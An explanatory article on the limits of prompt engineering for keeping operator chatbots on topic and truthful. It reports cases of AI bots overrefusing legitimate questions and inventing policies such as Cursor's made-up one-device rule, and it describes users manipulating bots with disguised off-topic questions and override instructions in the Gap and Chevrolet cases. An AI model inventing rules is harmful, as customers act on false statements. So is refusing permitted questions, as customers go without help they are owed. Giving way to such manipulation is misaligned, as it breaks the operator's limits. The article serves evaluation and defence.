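# Why prompts alone do not keep a chatbot on topic and accurate

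## How a company instructs a chatbot, and two ways it fails

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train LLMs on an enormous amount of writing, after which the models can discuss tax law, write code or suggest a recipe without further preparation. Most organisations that put a chatbot on their website want it to answer only questions about their own products or services, and to answer them correctly. The cheapest way to get such a chatbot is to rent a general model and write instructions for it. The company, school or public body that does this is the chatbot's operator. Prompt engineering means improving the chatbot by rewording its instructions, without changing the model or adding other software.

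Small organisations often use a plugin, ready-made software that puts a chat window on a website and passes the messages to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 such plugins, which together ran on more than 10,000 sites, including those of local governments, universities and airports. They sampled 300 random sites that used the most popular plugin and obtained the instructions for 219 of the bots. Most operators had written little themselves. In 76% of cases the text contained more than four-fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. About 97% included an order to turn away questions outside the bot's job. These figures come from one plugin, so they describe small websites, not banks or airlines with their own engineers.

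The second most common template accounts for 33% of those prompts, behind a shorter one at 36%. (These shares seem to count every prompt under its nearest template, even if it isn't a close copy.) The template gives the model the role of a friendly assistant who helps users with their inquiries, then lists four constraints. The bot must never mention its data to the user. If the user changes the subject, it must politely steer back. It must "rely exclusively on the training data provided" and give a "fallback response" for anything the data does not cover. It must not take on tasks unrelated to its role.

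The template's author evidently uses "training data" to mean the pages the operator uploaded, but the term normally means the huge body of writing the model learned from. The template also refers to a fallback response but does not contain one.

### What the model reads

Suppose a bicycle shop pastes this template into its plugin, and a customer asks whether she can return a helmet after three weeks. The plugin puts together one long text that starts with the template. The template is the system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role, rules and limits. The plugin may also search the shop's documents and add the passages that best match the question, a method called retrieval. Any earlier messages in the conversation come next, followed by the customer's question.

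Labels in the text mark who supplied each part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, reserves "system" for OpenAI's own messages and labels the operator's instructions "developer". It labels customers' messages "user" and the model's replies "assistant". Plugins and other firms commonly put the operator's instructions under "system", hence the term "system prompt".

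The operator can also add few-shot examples, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. The shop might invent a customer's question about delivery times, write the ideal reply, and place both before the real conversation under the "user" and "assistant" labels, as though the exchange had already happened. OpenAI explicitly allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. The model tends to follow the pattern of these examples in its own replies.

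All of this has to fit into the context window, the text the model can take into account when it writes its next words. Each model's window holds a fixed maximum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the limit, the software tends to keep the newest and most relevant messages and drops others, and the user may not notice.

From the text in the window the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. If the shop's returns page is in the window, then after the words "You can return the helmet within" the token "30" might get a probability of 0.96, "14" might get 0.02 and "60" might get 0.01. (These figures are invented.) The probability of a whole answer made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ is the product of the steps:

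$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid\text{context},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The operator's system prompt and the customer's messages are both part of the "context", and the system prompt affects the answer only through that context. It can make an off-topic or false reply much less likely, but it cannot rule one out, because the model gives every token some probability above zero.

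Operators can reduce chance with a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. Kaya and colleagues found that plugins typically use 0 or 0.2, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Low settings make a bot's answers more repeatable, but the most likely token can still be wrong, and customers can word the same question in many ways, each with its own set of probabilities.

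### Why the operator's rules usually win

Because the customer's words and the operator's words end up in one text, they can contradict each other. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a bot whose operator allows it to reply only with a single haiku. If a user asks for three to choose from, the bot cannot satisfy both the user and the operator.

The accepted answer is that the system message takes priority when it conflicts with what the user asks. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system message above the user and the user above text from outside tools. It also tested writing the ranking into the system message instead, but training worked far better. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later added a paragraph stating the order of priority to the prompts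 of existing models and found no noticeable improvement.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking down as a formal rule. Start with the set of all possible replies, $B_0$, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. Source number $i$ allows a certain set of replies, $C_i$. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

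Each lower source can therefore narrow the choice of replies, as long as at least one remains. A reply cannot be both one haiku and three, so the request for three does not apply.

OpenAI trains the model to follow this rule by generating conversations that contain a conflict, sampling several replies from the model, scoring them with a short script, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This training changes only the probabilities, so the model usually follows the operator's instructions but can still produce a reply that breaks them. No program checks each reply against the rule before the customer sees it, so the operator has no guarantee that the model will comply.

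OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in a new situation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates three kinds of breakdown: the model misses the relevant instruction, ranks the instructions wrongly, or reaches the right conclusion in its reasoning but still writes a reply that breaks the rule.

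Even so, the trained preference has become much stronger. In early 2025, *Control Illusion*, by Geng, Li and colleagues, tested six leading models and found that they did not reliably rank one instruction above another, even in simple conflicts about formatting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* reported that extra training had raised the score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user.

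The broadest recent measurement, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), tested 32 model configurations in 499 scenarios where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. Among the twelve reported in detail, GPT-5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time and the weakest, an open model from the Qwen family, 60.4%. So a shop's result depends heavily on which model its plugin uses.

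Wording also made a large difference. Average compliance was 78.3% when the system prompt stated a rule plainly, and 93.2% when it added strengthening clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version, which also prescribed a scripted refusal, scored only 85.0%, but replies to it had to both follow the original rule and include the script, so the drop may only reflect missing scripts. Every scenario had a single user message, so these figures don't show how well the rules hold over a long, wandering conversation.

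### Off topic, or untrue

The template contains two instructions, to stay on the subject and to rely on the supplied data, and a bot can break one while following the other.

Scope is the set of questions the operator wants the chatbot to answer. Few operators list them. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a recipe app only describes the bot's job, but the bot should still steer a user who asks for sports news back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the instructions. The model has to infer the scope, and some cases are unclear, such as whether the bicycle shop wants its bot to plan a weekend ride.

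A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the sources the chatbot was meant to use. With the shop's returns page giving customers 30 days, the possibilities look like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Helmets can go back within 30 days. | Helmets can go back within 60 days. |
| Out of scope | France won the 1998 football World Cup. | Brazil won the 1998 football World Cup. |

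Only the top left reply is what the shop wants. The top right one is a hallucination, the bottom left one a scope failure, and the bottom right one is both. (Strictly, the correct football answer also breaks the rule about relying on supplied data, since nothing in the shop's documents supports it.)

In theory, that one rule would prevent both failures, since a bot that made only claims supported by the shop's documents could neither invent a 60-day policy nor talk about the World Cup. In practice, the two failures require different checks. A system can tell from the question alone that football has nothing to do with bicycles. To catch the error in "60 days", it has to compare that claim with the right sentence on the right page, and do the same for every other claim in the reply.

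A perfect topic rule would not correct the 60-day answer, because the customer did ask about a return. A better-informed model would change its answer from Brazil to France, but it would still answer football questions at the shop's expense. Kaya and colleagues interpret the near-universal instructions to refuse off-topic questions as an attempt to prevent abuse and control costs.

Across the 32 configurations that McCauley and colleagues scored, compliance averaged 93.8% for limits on topic and stance and 84.5% for rules about reporting information faithfully. The gap within a single model can be much wider. Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, scored 97.9% on topic and stance and 74.0% on faithful reporting; DeepSeek V3.1 scored 95.4% and 64.8%. GPT-5.2 scored higher on faithful reporting (96.5%) than on topic and stance (89.7%).

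In the faithfulness scenarios, the user pushed the model to distort, invent or leave out information, whereas a customer with a helmet to return just wants to know the policy. The 74.0% figure therefore does not estimate how often such a bot would make up a returns policy without that pressure. The scores do show that a model can be good at following one kind of rule and poor at following the other.

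### What strictness costs

False refusal means declining a question that the chatbot should have answered. A bot that answers every question with "Hmm, I am not sure", the reply that the 36% template prescribes for questions the data does not cover, never leaves its subject or states a falsehood, but it also never helps a customer. Strict instructions about unrelated subjects can also cause false refusals. If a customer writes that she has broken her wrist and wants to return an unridden bike, the bot may treat her message as a medical question and refuse to answer, even though she is asking about returns.

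Training can produce the same fault, because refusing is an easy way to score well on tests of obedience. Guo and colleagues checked for it with requests that looked forbidden but that the operator had permitted, such as revealing a PIN that was not secret. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.79 on these before the extra training and 1.00 after it, though the training had included similar tasks. On a comparable test from another dataset, the score barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90.

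The fault is rarer with ordinary requests. When a request fitted the system prompt's topic rule, McCauley and colleagues recorded outright refusals in 0.46% of cases and replies that did not do what the user had asked in a further 1.10%.

Even low failure rates like these add up on a busy website. At 10,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 bad conversations a day, or 36,500 a year. Such a rate is also hard to detect before launch. An operator who tries 50 questions has a $0.99^{50}$ chance, about 60%, of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator would need to try 299 questions.

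The mix of questions matters as much as the failure rates. Suppose 5% of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations are off topic (another invented figure). In the benchmark, models told to discuss only certain topics did so 97.1% of the time, so the bot would wrongly answer about 15 of the 500 off-topic questions. At a false refusal rate of 0.46%, it would wrongly refuse about 44 of the 9,500 on-topic ones. Customers' questions may differ from benchmark prompts, so the real numbers could be quite different. But on these figures, a stricter prompt that halved the scope failures and doubled the false refusals would prevent about 7 wrong answers a day while adding about 44 wrong refusals.

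## Company chatbots that failed in public

In March 2026, software developers noticed that Pepper, the chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer programming questions and write Python code. Nishant Hooda, whose company Docket sells tools for testing chatbots, posted an example on LinkedIn. On 24 March, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that Chipotle had changed Pepper so that customers could no longer get it to discuss unrelated topics. The article does not explain how. Chipotle might have reworded the instructions, added a separate check on incoming questions, or both.

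No customer was harmed. Chipotle bore the cost, since an operator pays for the computing behind every answer, including the long ones about Python. CX Foundation called the incident a minor embarrassment and thought it would have been serious only if it had involved prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

Pepper is also a poor test of prompt engineering. Chipotle launched it in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, it runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. A 2020 ordering script could not have written new Python code on request, so someone had presumably connected a general language model to it by 2026. Neither outlet reports which model it was or what instructions it was given.

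The Information, a technology news site, reported that the chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website had answered questions about sex toys, intimacy products and Nazi Germany. It also reported that Sierra, the start-up behind the chatbot, had apologised to Gap earlier that month. Rezolve Ai (2025), a rival seller of shopping chatbots, wrote in a press release of 18 December that the article had come out that week, so the apology was in December 2025.

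Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had spent about a week trying to trick the bots of more than a dozen of its clients. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap's bot, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Guardrails are separate programs or models that check questions before the chatbot answers them or answers before they go out. Sierra corrected the settings, and the bot stayed online.

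If that account is right, this incident is the closest of these to an experiment, because one person attacked a dozen or more bots and only the one without working guardrails failed. That suggests that the instructions in Gap's bot could not stop a determined user on their own. But the instructions are unpublished, and a company spokesperson may use "guardrails" loosely to include topic rules in the prompt itself. Sierra also has an obvious reason to blame a wrong setting rather than a fault in its design.

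The Information's reporter seems to have needed no tricks to get two other companies' chatbots off topic. Glean sells AI search software. When asked how much vodka to buy for a holiday party of about 20 people, its website chatbot recommended two to three bottles. It also answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. AutoRabit's software helps developers manage their code. When asked about magic mushrooms, its chatbot recommended a smaller dose for first-time users. These questions were far outside the companies' business, and a working topic rule would have blocked them. It is unknown whether either bot had any topic rule.

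Other companies that explained a failure also pointed to something more mundane than a model ignoring its rules. In January 2024 the chatbot of DPD, a parcel firm, swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was; the firm cited a faulty system update. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother without any prompting from customers. Woolworths traced this to text that people had written to make Olive more personable, and took the text out. Stricter obedience to the script would not have helped there, because the trouble came from the script. (Virgin Money had the reverse problem in 2025, when its bot objected to the word "virgin".)

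### Rules that did not exist

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy excluded requests made after the trip. The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct rule.

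According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt bought full-price one-way tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. Moffatt still got no refund, and says they did not accept the $200 coupon the airline offered as a goodwill gesture.

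The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in all with interest and fees. (It made two addition errors of ten dollars each, both in Air Canada's favour. The fares and taxes it lists give damages of $670.88.)

Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, though people often assume that one invented the policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still chose from a small set of answers that employees had written in advance. If Air Canada's chatbot worked this way, a person wrote the false sentence and a prompt played no part in the error.

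In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, found that moving to a second computer logged them out of the first. One wrote to the support address and got a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Cursor had no such rule. "Sam" was a generative AI system, and the customer had no way to tell. Other users read about the supposed rule on Reddit, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote publicly that users were free to work on several machines and that the reply had come from a support bot. He apologised, said the customer had received a refund, and linked the logouts to a recent change in how the software handled login sessions. Cursor also began labelling AI-written support emails.

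These errors need different remedies. A person or program at Air Canada could have caught the false refund rule by comparing the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to. Cursor had no one-device rule. Its bot made one up as a plausible explanation for a fault the company had not yet diagnosed, when it should have said it did not know and transferred the customer to a person. Searching the company's documents would have helped only if the bot had declined to answer when it found nothing.

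### What a news story leaves out

One authentic transcript proves that a chatbot in public use can give a certain answer, but not how often it does. The same front-page screenshot could come from a busy chatbot that goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations or from one that goes wrong once in ten. Sierra's statement comes closest to a count, but it covers attacks on its clients' bots, not their ordinary conversations.

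News coverage probably also makes off-topic answers look more common, relative to false ones, than they are. People share a burrito bot that writes Python because it is funny and obviously a mistake. A false refund period looks just like a true one, so the customer may never find out, or may find out months later without a record of the conversation, whereas Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

Showing that prompting was inadequate in any of these cases would require at least the text of the prompt, the name of the model and the full conversation. None of the accounts of Chipotle, Gap, Glean, AutoRabit, Air Canada or Cursor supplies all three. The operator may have left out the topic rule or written it badly, or the model may have broken a well-written rule, and outsiders cannot tell which happened. Controlled tests, such as the one on 21 narrow chatbots in the next section, can distinguish these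 possibilities because the researchers know what instructions each bot had.

Some of the people who retell these stories also have something to sell. Rezolve Ai's chief executive called the Gap episode "a design failure" of generic language models in a press release that describes the company's own product as "non-hallucinatory by construction" but includes no test results. Sierra's explanation, that a setting was wrong, fits the known facts at least as well. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, more modestly told CX Foundation that operators should enforce scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt". That advice is sensible, but Jacobs had not diagnosed what went wrong at Chipotle.

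### Who answers for a false statement

A customer who has lost money has little reason to care how good the chatbot's prompt was. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered a chatbot part of the company's website, and the company responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

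The legal claim against Air Canada was negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the company was negligent in making it, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. A false reply alone therefore doesn't make a company liable. An operator with records of careful testing might have a better defence than Air Canada, which failed to persuade the tribunal that it had taken reasonable care.

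Whether the customer reasonably relied on what the chatbot said also matters. In December 2023, Chris Bakke tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new car for $1, and the dealership did not honour the deal. He would have had trouble showing that he reasonably believed the offer.

Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why the page titled "Bereavement travel" was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other wasn't, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

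It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends. Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The decision also comes from a small-claims body. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) notes that the decision does not bind South African courts and that no reported case there has yet raised the question. It says judges there could well reason the same way, and adds that the risk may extend to AI systems run by outside suppliers, an arrangement like Gap's with Sierra.

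A German court has since gone further, in a case about a search engine. Google's AI Overviews, which appear with the search results, are summaries of web pages written by a language model. LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court's ruling of 28 May, concerned overviews that linked two publishing companies to subscription traps and other shady practices. The overviews appeared when someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The model opened one overview with "Yes" and wrote that the business was known for dubious practices. It had mixed in material about unrelated companies.

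German law treats a search engine leniently when it merely lists other people's pages. The operator has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google claimed the same protection for the overviews, and the court refused it. The overviews had their own wording and structure, they answered the searcher's question directly, and, most importantly, they contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The page listed as the first source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers at all. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements, for which Google was directly liable. (In technical terms, retrieval had supplied real pages and the model had still written sentences that those pages did not support.)

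The judges also gave practical reasons. Google can compare an overview with the pages beneath it far more easily than it can investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate. The publishers could not sue the owners of those websites, because the owners had never made the false claims. The court did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained on 2 February 2026 and Google still had not made the comparison. Eight days after the complaint, a search still brought up a similar text.

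Like Air Canada, Google argued that users could check the information themselves, since they could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference, because someone who publishes a false statement is liable for it even if a reader could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply that principle to newspaper headlines that make sense without the article. The overview was complete in itself and did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to open every link to verify it.

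The tribunal in British Columbia had asked whether a customer acted reasonably, while the Munich court was protecting companies that had never used the overview. The Munich court's order did not depend on any fault by Google. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. Neither decision establishes what difference a prominent warning beside the answer would have made.

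The Munich ruling is an interim injunction that carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It was not final when Connor (2026) reported it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The court rejected two of the publishers' complaints and ordered them to pay a fifth of the court costs. Google described the errors as "specific and narrow" in a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, and announced an appeal. Google also told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but the court had found that no linked page connected the publishers with the companies in question.

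## Twenty-one narrow chatbots tested with off-topic questions

Outsiders cannot tell why Chipotle's bot wrote Python, because they have never seen its instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *OffTopicEval* by writing the instructions for 21 narrow chatbots themselves. They ran the chatbots on 26 language models and counted how often the bots refused off-topic questions and accepted legitimate ones. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, included *OffTopicEval* in its 2026 programme.

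The bots do the kind of work companies give to chatbots. BankHelper answers general banking questions, MediScheduler books medical appointments, TripPlanner suggests itineraries, and HRHelper explains pay and leave. Each has a system prompt of about a page. It starts with the bot's role, tasks, permitted actions and prohibited actions, which include discussing unrelated subjects. It then gives rules for handling users who try to talk the bot out of its instructions, and a fixed fallback sentence for anything out of scope. It ends with a few sample exchanges, some of them refusals, and a summary that repeats the rules.

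The study therefore tests instructions and few-shot examples together. Its prompts are also far more thorough than the templates Kaya and colleagues found on small websites.

Each bot received three sets of questions, all multiple choice:

- **In scope.** ChatGPT-5 read the bot's system prompt and wrote 50 questions that a user might ask. Three people checked them and replaced any that they did not all consider in scope.
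- **Plainly off topic.** Every bot got the same 3,351 short questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to virology.
- **Disguised.** A Llama model rewrote each of those exam questions separately for each bot, so that it looked like part of the bot's normal work but still asked the same thing.

A second model compared the disguised questions with the originals and judged the content unchanged in 98.55% of cases. But the disguise made the questions harder. When five models answered both versions of BankHelper's questions, they picked the same option only 73–77% of the time.

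### How the score works

Lei and colleagues combine the three results into one score. Let $A$ be the percentage of in-scope questions a model accepts, and $R$ the average of its two refusal rates. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{2AR}{A+R},\qquad R=\frac{R_{\text{plain}}+R_{\text{disguised}}}{2}$$

Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, accepted 99.62% of in-scope questions. It refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic ones and 4.21% of the disguised ones, so $R=36.97$ and

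$$S=\frac{2\times 99.62\times 36.97}{99.62+36.97}=53.9$$

An ordinary average of $A$ and $R$ would have been 68.3. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero for a bot that refuses everything or answers everything.

The disguised questions strongly affect this score. A model that handled every undisguised question correctly but fell for every disguised one would score 66.7.

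### Results depend on the model

Twenty of the models are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The other six are closed models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to in 2025. These are the English results for all six closed models and seven of the open ones, in percent:

| Model | Accepts in-scope | Refuses plain off-topic | Refuses disguised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
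| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
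| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

Scores ranged from 24 to 97.5 across models given the same 21 prompts. An operator who tested one of these prompts on Claude Opus 4.1 would conclude that prompting works, but would find that Llama-3.1 8B, given the same prompt, answered three-quarters of plain exam questions.

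A model's brand is a poor guide to how well it will stay on topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same company as Opus, answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps it handled the disguised questions as attempts at manipulation, which companies train models to resist, and a plain chemistry question as an ordinary request for help. GPT-4o mini was too strict instead, and refused more than a third of legitimate questions. Both are small models, which cost less to run and so appeal to operators of simple website bots.

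The ranking can also mislead an operator whose users are mostly honest, because the score gives acceptance and refusal equal weight, while such an operator receives far more on-topic questions than off-topic ones. Suppose the benchmark's rates applied to the bicycle shop from earlier, with 9,500 on-topic and 500 off-topic conversations a day, and nobody disguised an off-topic question. Mistral 24B, the highest-scoring open model in the table, would answer almost no off-topic questions but would turn away about 2,550 genuine customers. Llama-3.3 70B, which scored 26 points lower, would wrongly answer about 150 questions and wrongly refuse about 36. Qwen-3 235B would make fewer than 100 mistakes in total, about as many as GPT-5.

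### Size, reasoning, language and an earlier slip

Very small models did badly. Among the Qwen-3 models without reasoning, those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 31 and 17. Scores rose to 51 at 4 billion parameters and 79 at 8 billion, but larger models did no better. Those with 14, 30, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 72, 65, 72 and 78.

Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, lowered the scores of five of seven Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 72 to 34. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons at length is more likely to produce a justification for accepting a disguised request. But the other two models improved, from 65 to 89 and from 51 to 79. Their reasoning versions are separately trained models, while the other five are single models with reasoning switched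 on or off, so the training may matter more than the reasoning.

The researchers also translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi. On average, the twelve open models in the main comparison refused 26% of disguised questions in English, 34% in Chinese and 44% in Hindi, possibly just because translation weakened the disguise. They also accepted fewer legitimate questions in Hindi (81%) than in English (88%). Some of the published scores for Chinese and Hindi don't match the paper's own formula (Gemma-3 12B gets 13.9 in Chinese, but its rates imply 38.9), so the rates are safer to use. The rates are also inconsistent in places. Mistral's acceptance rate in Hindi is 49% in one table and 67% in another, for what looks like the same setup.

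A bot that had already gone off topic once was much more likely to do it again. For HRHelper, the researchers opened the conversation with a disguised question the model had previously answered, then asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral still refused plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. Qwen-3 30B's rate fell less, from 94.9% to 69.5%.

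A likely reason is that the earlier reply stays in the context window and acts as an example of the bot answering off topic. However, the test covered only one bot, HRHelper, which was unusually strict. Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of HRHelper's disguised questions at the outset but only 4.2% across all 21 bots, so its refusal rate on most of them could not have fallen much further.

Ordinary conversation can also weaken refusals, though to a lesser degree. After several legitimate banking questions, BankHelper refused fewer off-topic ones on most of the five models tested. This kind of decline matters more in long conversations, which the next section covers.

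### What each part of the prompt added

To see which instructions mattered, Lei and colleagues tested five open models, adding one part of the prompt at a time. With only the opening description of its role, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. Adding the lists of tasks and of allowed and forbidden behaviour raised this to 33%. Adding the rules against manipulation raised it to 73%, probably because they included an instruction to stay strictly within the bot's subject. Adding the fallback sentence raised it to 85%.

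After the sample exchanges were added, four of the five models refused fewer off-topic questions, both plain and disguised. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 85% to 81% on plain questions, and Mistral's fell from 84% to 75% on disguised ones. Only Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate rose, from 75% to 86% on plain questions and slightly on disguised ones.

The choice of samples may be the reason. Three of BankHelper's four samples show the bot giving a helpful answer, and the fourth shows it refusing a user who tells it to ignore its rules and transfer money. None shows a polite customer asking about something unrelated, which is the case an operator would most want the model to imitate. This is only a guess, since the researchers did not try other samples. They also added the parts of the prompt in a fixed order, so the samples might still have helped a shorter prompt that had no fallback sentence.

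Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions also fell from 91% to 72% as its prompt grew. Lei and colleagues describe the effect of longer prompts on legitimate questions as small, which was true for Llama-3.3 but not for Mistral. On disguised questions, Llama-3.3 never got above 5% with any prompt.

### Two repairs

Lei and colleagues suspected that an off-topic question, coming just before the reply, weakens the model's attention to the system prompt. They tried adding a short text after each question. One version told the model to forget the text above, go back to the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The other told it to reduce the question to its simplest form first, which strips away any disguise, and then decide. The scores below are for English, with the share of legitimate questions accepted in brackets:

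| Model | No repair | Return to system prompt | Reduce the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 (99.6%) | 95.0 (98.3%) | 77.3 (91.4%) |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 (84.6%) | 91.9 (86.2%) | 83.2 (88.6%) |
| Phi-4 | 70.3 (95.1%) | 86.8 (84.4%) | 88.6 (90.8%) |
| Mistral 24B | 80.0 (73.1%) | 88.7 (79.7%) | 84.6 (76.3%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 (73.7%) | 51.2 (37.1%) | 57.5 (92.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 (99.1%) | 91.9 (98.2%) | 92.2 (98.4%) |
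| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 (96.7%) | 71.4 (56.6%) | 83.6 (81.9%) |

Llama-3.3's gain of 41 points is the best result for prompt engineering in the study. The model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted nearly all the legitimate ones. So it could already recognise most off-topic questions, but the original prompt had not made it refuse them.

With the same text, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of legitimate questions, which lowered its score by 13 points. Flash-Lite's acceptance fell from 97% to 57%. In Chinese, the text raised Gemma's score by 24 points, but Mistral's acceptance fell from 75% to 30%. An operator could not have predicted these results from the wording and would have to test the repair on the exact model and language in use.

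It is also unclear which part of the repairs did the work. Both versions made the model begin its reply with "Yes" or "No", to show whether it would answer. That forces an explicit decision about scope before the model writes anything else, and may explain much of the gain by itself. The researchers did not test it separately. (A prompt of this kind comes close to a guardrail that screens questions, except that the same model both makes the decision and writes the answer.)

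Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, was not an easy alternative to prompting. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of questions to answer and to refuse. Gemma-3 27B's score fell by 6 points, and Qwen-3 4B's fell from 51 to 9.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tried to make the system prompt count for more by changing how the software picks tokens. At each step they ran the model twice, once with the operator's prompt and once with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a raw score, $z$, from which the software works out its probability. They then exaggerated the difference between the two:

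$$z=z_{\text{operator}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{operator}}-z_{\text{generic}})$$

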